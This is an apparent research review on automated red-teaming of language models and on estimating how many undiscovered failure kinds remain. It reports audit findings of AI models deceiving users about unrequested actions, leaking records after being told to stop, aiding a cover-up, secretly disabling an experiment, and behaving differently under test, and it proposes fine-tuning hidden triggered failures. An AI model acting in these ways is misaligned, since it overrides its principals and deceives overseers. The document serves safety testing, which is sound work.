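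It is harder to show that a failure is new. In another run, Llama 3 8B got stuck repeating the same reasoning about a logic puzzle. Lu and colleagues call failures like this genuine discoveries for the GPT-4o scientist, because its training data ended before that Llama model was released, but they acknowledge that such failures were already known in smaller models. Whether a failure is novel therefore depends on the observer, as in the definition of novelty by Hughes and colleagues.

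*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that interpret images. It trains a questioner that adapts to the model's answers and asks about less noticeable objects. The researchers checked their measures of failure severity and variety against human judgement.

### Audits for behaviour nobody requested

An AI system can also misbehave without anyone attacking it, for instance by flattering a user or hiding a mistake. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that looks for such behaviour. People write short instructions describing situations to explore, and an auditor model then plays the users and simulates any tools the tested model needs. A judge model scores the conversations and picks out the most worrying for people to read.

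The first release used 111 instructions to test 14 models for listed behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), self-preservation and power-seeking. One set of scenarios placed models in fictional companies, where the models found evidence of wrongdoing. Some tried to report it to outsiders, which Anthropic had already seen in earlier tests. More surprisingly, they sometimes tried to report supposed wrongdoing that was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

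Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. Its researchers changed one part of the scenario at a time, which provides evidence about causes that a filled cell in an archive does not. Models reported the wrongdoing less often when it was less serious, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the models had less freedom to act on their own.

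The version of the tool described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had 181 instructions and used judge models from three companies. Grok 4 scored unusually high for deceiving users. When researchers read the conversations, they found that it often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. The scoring list had separate entries for unrequested action and deception, but researchers could see the link between them only by reading the conversations.

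Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri in a similar way. They thought of scenarios, had Petri run them, and reviewed the conversations by hand. In one scenario, a company founder tries to hide a payment from investors. GPT-5.5 helped with the cover-up in some runs. In another run, it turned against the founder, leaked records to a lawyer, and warned the investors after being told to stop. A judge that checked only whether the model had helped commit fraud could have missed the second problem.

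In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an experiment that it objected to. When Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this again, while the other models almost never did. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had developed the scenario by testing it on only some of the models.

Another problem with audits is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the rate at which its Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47%. But the changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. If a failure disappears after such a change, it may have been a reaction to the test, or the model may have missed the opportunity to misbehave.

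Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Outside groups can therefore check a developer's findings, but if they use the same scenarios and judges, they may repeat the developer's mistakes.

### When a failure counts as new

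A failure should count as a new kind only if its cause is not already on the list, it happens again, and someone or something other than the search's own judge confirms it.

The first test needs a rule for telling causes apart. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) defines a failure mode as all the incidents that one concrete safeguard would detect or prevent. Under this definition, two failures are separate if the safeguard for the first would not detect or prevent the second.

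Whether two failures count as one mode can still depend on the safeguard. A program that checks whether GPT-4o made every requested edit would catch the forgotten word but not the arithmetic error, so those would be two failure modes. Training the model to follow sequences of steps might fix both, which would make them one. Researchers therefore need to decide how narrow a safeguard should be before they count. They also need to list known failures in advance, including published ones, or an old problem such as Llama's repetition could count as a discovery.

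For the second test, researchers should try to reproduce the failure in fresh runs and with different names and details, since a result that depends on one exact wording may be only a single faulty input. Rare failures take many runs to detect. If a failure occurs 10% of the time, 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once. If it occurs 1% of the time, the chance is only 18%.

The third test can use a program that checks the outcome, a judge with different weaknesses, or people who know the subject. The test should cover the proposed cause as well as the failure, ideally by changing that cause and seeing whether the failure goes away. The table applies all three tests to four of the findings.

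| Finding | Was the cause already listed? | Did it happen again? | Who or what confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o forgets one of three edits | Nobody had told the search to look for it, but Lu and colleagues did not establish a cause | The system records a failure mode only if the subject fails consistently | People checked the automatic scoring in general, but not the cause |
| A robot reaches for an empty spot | The archive had no label for it | Yes, in several trials on a physical robot | Researchers saw it on the robot, but did not test the cause separately |
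| Grok 4 acts without being asked, then misrepresents it | Both behaviours were listed separately, but not the pattern | Yes, in several conversations | Researchers read the conversations, but did not isolate a cause |
| Models report harmless acts as wrongdoing | Reporting real wrongdoing was known, but this version was surprising | Anthropic saw it "sometimes", without giving a separate rate | Researchers changed the scenario and found several factors that affected reporting in general |

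The last finding has the best evidence about its causes. People did much of the work by writing the scenarios, recognising that the behaviour was odd and deciding what to change next.

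## How to test whether discovery is continuing

Once researchers have a rule for whether a failure is new, they can count new failures as a search runs and see whether the count is still rising. Most studies of automated attacks instead report success rates or embedding distances, neither of which can replace the count.

An attack success rate can rise while the attacker abandons every trick but one. Embedding distance, which Tava used to calculate attack diversity retention, can be large when an attacker applies one trick to many topics. It can also be small when two attacks exploit different weaknesses. For instance, of two nearly identical texts, one might work because the defender complies with users who claim to be nurses, and the other because a filter misses a misspelt word.

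### The discovery curve

A discovery curve counts each failure mode once, when it first passes the tests for a new kind, and plots the total against search effort. Effort must include failed attacks and training, because otherwise an attacker that trained for a month and then sent ten attacks would appear to have needed little effort. The table shows three invented searches.

| Attacks sent | Flat curve | Slowing curve | Steady curve |
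|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 40,000 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 80,000 | 12 | 30 | 96 |

The flat search has stopped discovering failure modes. In the slowing search, each doubling of effort adds six failure modes, so the effort needed to find the next one rises exponentially, as Böhme and Falk found in fuzzing. The steady search needs the same effort for each discovery. Nobody could distinguish the three searches after the first 10,000 attacks.

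Discovery can resume even after a long flat stretch. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tracked how many different paths through a program's code a fuzzer had tried. On an image-processing library, the count seemed to level off at about 3,000 paths shortly before hour six, then rose sharply and reached 4,944 by hour 12. The fuzzer's built-in stopping rule would also have ended the tests of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, after six hours. Those tests had found an average of 1,041 paths by then and went on to find 1,444.

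*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a discovery curve for attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The paper's program evolves prompts in six categories of failure, including data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. With equal numbers of queries, it found 47 vulnerabilities, compared with 23 for another automated method, 18 for standard templates, 12 for three human experts and 5 for random prompts. Over a 20-hour run, the program kept finding more vulnerabilities while the other methods levelled off.

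A separate test by Wei and colleagues, which varied the maximum number of prompts, is less encouraging.

| Limit on prompts | Vulnerabilities found | New attack patterns among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 12 |
| None | 52 | 13 |

The efficiency figures imply that the unlimited run used roughly 4,700 prompts. Using nearly five times as many prompts added five vulnerabilities and one new pattern, so discovery appears to be slowing.

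Wei and colleagues scored each method on six measures: discoveries per unit of time, categories covered, severity, false positives, reproducibility and novelty. Measuring more than the number of discoveries is useful because a method can find many vulnerabilities and still miss whole categories. When the program no longer had to cover all six categories, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two categories. The novelty score is weaker evidence because it measures distance from known prompts, so an old weakness in new wording could score highly.

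### Estimating what the search has missed

Ecologists who catch 1,000 beetles in a forest know that they have missed some species and want to know how many. Böhme's framework, STADS, applies their methods to software testing by treating each test input as a captured animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. Its main hypothesis is that the rare kinds already found contain almost all the available information about the kinds still missing. A search has probably missed some kinds if many of those it found appeared only once, and it has probably found most of what it can reach if every kind appeared dozens of times.

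The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of failures so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. This works because, if we remove one failure at random, the chance that it was the only one of its kind, and so would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, is *f*₁ / *n*.

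Another estimator, Chao1, uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice, and *S*, the number of kinds found so far, to estimate a lower bound on the total:

total number of kinds ≈ *S* + ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

Suppose a red team has confirmed 1,000 failures of 40 kinds, and has seen 12 of those kinds once and 6 twice. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so the team should expect to confirm about 83 more failures to find a new kind. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of kinds is 40 + 0.999 × 144/12, or about 52. Because Chao1 is a lower bound, the team probably has at least 12 kinds left to find.

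The 1.2% chance is per confirmed failure. If 5% of attacks succeed, the team sent 20,000 attacks to get its 1,000 failures, and the chance that its next attack reveals a new kind of failure is 0.06%.

A related formula in Böhme's paper predicts that another 1,000 failures would raise the number of kinds found from 40 to about 48. The team can record this prediction before continuing. If it then finds 25 new kinds instead of eight, either the first estimate was poor or the search can now reach failures it could not reach before. Advocates of tournaments expect the search to improve in this way, so they can use the prediction as a baseline.

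Chao1 gives a lower bound because the missing kinds may be much rarer than those seen once. If the defender had 100 further failure modes, each responsible for one failure in a million, the team's sample would probably contain none of them. The estimate would then still be 52, although the defender had at least 140 failure modes. In Böhme's tests on the program libxml2, the estimate rose as the search continued. The totals in the last column are approximate because they come from averages over ten runs.

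| Hours of testing | Paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,071 | 8,850 |
| 48 | 6,672 | 9,910 |
| 100 | 7,656 | 11,600 |
| 800 | 10,846 | not given |

By hour 800, the search had found more paths than either of the first two estimates of the total. The method was more accurate on four of the six programs in the study, where its estimates came within 10% of the reference total in the first 12 hours.

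Mistakes in sorting failures do more damage, because both formulas depend on the rarest kinds. Suppose six of the team's 12 single sightings were false alarms by the judge. The team would then have 34 kinds, and Chao1 would give a total of 37 instead of 52. Ecologists make such mistakes too. Böhme cites a study in which experts judged whether two bumblebee pictures showed the same species and were right only 60% of the time.

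### When the attacker learns

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that each kind of failure has a fixed chance of turning up. A learning attacker changes those chances, which causes an error called adaptive bias.

A fuzzer that saves useful inputs and alters them becomes more likely to find related bugs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the chance of a new discovery for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted these estimates might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. A tournament that builds new attacks from an archive of earlier ones could cause the same error.

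Mode collapse also makes the estimates misleading. If the red team's next 1,000 failures are all of the kind it has found most often, the estimated chance of finding a new kind falls from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the defender has just as many undiscovered kinds of failure as before.

An archive can also make the estimate far too high if it records only new kinds of failure. Each kind then appears exactly once in the log, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is a new kind is 100%. The log has to include the duplicates that the archive discards.

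Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain that estimates can also be too high because discoveries often arrive together. In their invented example, the hundredth run of a program enters an unexplored section and raises the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. The usual Good-Turing formula then gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives three runs out of 100, or 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A red team should likewise count conversations, since a single long conversation may reveal a leak, a lie about the leak and an attempt to hide the evidence.

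Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, propose a repair for adaptive bias:

1. Cut the record of the search into overlapping stretches, each short enough that the search changes little within it.
2. Shuffle the order of the results within each stretch, so that they resemble a sample from a search that does not learn.
3. Estimate the rate of discovery in each shuffled stretch.
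4. Plot the rates against time with both axes on logarithmic scales, where they fall roughly on a straight line, and extend the line.

On four of five programs, the predictions had at most a tenth of the standard method's error. Liyanage and colleagues observed the straight line in fuzzing, and it may not hold for language models. Retraining the defender could also break it, so each version needs its own estimate.

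With language models, the team can more simply save a copy of the attacker at intervals and sample several thousand attacks from each frozen copy against a frozen defender. The chance of finding each failure mode then stays fixed during each sample, so the ordinary formulas apply, although each estimate covers only what that copy can find.

Some researchers hope that adaptive bias fades by itself and is small once the number of kinds seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. By that rule, the red team with 12 kinds seen once and 6 seen twice should not yet trust its estimate. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the rule by running the same fuzzer with and without feedback from its earlier results. If the rule is right, the two versions should give similar estimates once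 those counts are equal.

### Planting known failures

No estimator can detect failures that lie completely outside a search's reach. To measure those, researchers need a defender whose failures they already know.

Software testers plant bugs in a program and count how many a fuzzer finds. In a variant, Attanayake and colleagues plan to generate artificial programs whose reachable code they know in advance, so they can check estimates of it against the right answer. A red team could similarly fine-tune a copy of the defender to fail under hidden conditions, for example to reveal an invented account number whenever two unrelated subjects come up in the same conversation.

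Suppose the organisers plant 20 failures, and a search finds 15 of them along with 30 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the search has found three-quarters of each, so the defender has about 40 natural failures in total. That assumption is the weak point of the estimate, because fine-tuning may produce failures that are unusually easy to trigger or may change the defender's behaviour elsewhere. The organisers can reduce the problem by planting failures at several levels of rarity, such as those triggered by one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 ordinary attacks, and comparing the results at each level.

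A search that recovers a planted failure once may not have explored it fully. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing examples of a rare behaviour specified in advance, such as swearing or switching languages. A text pattern defines each behaviour, so a program can check for it exactly. The benchmark measures how many calls to the model a method needs, how realistic its examples are and how well they cover the different forms of the behaviour. No method was both efficient and faithful to the model's real behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes the model on those samples. An attacker might therefore recover a planted failure in one odd form and miss the forms that users would encounter.

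### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some known failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size is very unlikely to show them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample of *n* outputs gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/*n*. Behaviours with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ would both almost certainly appear zero times in such a test.

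*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses the most dangerous prompts in a small sample to forecast what a much larger sample would contain. The method relies on each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question, and not just on whether the behaviour appeared. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will trigger the behaviour one time in 100.

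*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of a single rare event and proposes using the estimates as inputs to such forecasts. Both methods require someone to name the behaviour first, so they can't add a new kind of failure to a discovery curve. But they can show whether a search missed a known failure because the search method was poor or because the failure was too rare to find within the search's budget.

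### A tournament that could settle the dispute

These tools make it possible to compare the four views directly. Five searches would start from the same attacking model:

- Repeated sampling, in which the untrained attacker writes each attack with no memory of earlier ones.
- An archive of varied attacks.
- A league of current and past attackers and defenders.
- The archive and league combined.
- The same combination with permission to change the test settings, for instance by lengthening conversations or giving the defender new tools.

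Each search gets the same total budget, covering training, queries to the defender and calls to the judge. Advocates of each approach should choose its settings beforehand, so that they can't later blame a poor result on a poor descriptor or too few exploiters.

Every search runs once against a frozen defender and once against a defender that retrains at fixed intervals on the failures that search has found. The retrained defenders must keep answering harmless requests. Because these defenders will diverge, the organisers should also test each search's final attackers on a common set of defenders that none of these attackers has been run against.

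A separate team plants hidden families of failures, chosen so that the competing views predict different results.

| Planted family | What the search has to do | Which search should have an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Use one familiar trick | None |
| Combined | Merge two tricks that rarely work separately | Archive |
| Restored | Notice that an update has brought back an old weakness | League |
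| Out of bounds | Reach a setting that was not available at the start | Search that can change its settings |

Restored failures go in a separate count, since they are not new discoveries.

One judge guides the searches. Programs check the planted failures, and a second judge and human experts check the natural ones without knowing which search found them. The organisers write down in advance how they will decide whether two failures share a cause.

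Each search needs several random seeds, because single runs can mislead. If two searches are equally good and ties are impossible, one of them will win all three paired runs a quarter of the time. With ten paired runs, one will win all ten in about one in 500 tournaments. Running five searches against two kinds of defender, with ten seeds for each pairing, would take 100 runs. The organisers should also fix the stopping point in advance, so that nobody can end a run when its results look best.

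| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Archives keep discovery going | Repeated sampling finds as many failure modes, including the combined ones |
| Leagues keep discovery going | Against retrained defenders, the league finds no more failure modes than the archive and notices restored ones no sooner |
| Discovery requires changing challenges | The search that can change its settings finds no more confirmed failure modes than the same search without that ability |
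| Elaborate contests only exhaust the same failures sooner | An elaborate search keeps finding new failure modes after repeated sampling has levelled off, and sampling does not catch up with ten times the budget |

The extra budget in the last row tests the sceptics' claim that the league is only faster than repeated sampling. The claim holds if sampling eventually finds everything the league found. If sampling never finds the combined failures, the league found something that sampling could not, at least within that budget.

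A sceptic could still reply that every curve would eventually have flattened. No finite experiment can rule that out, so both sides would have to agree on a deadline, such as when developers usually replace the model.
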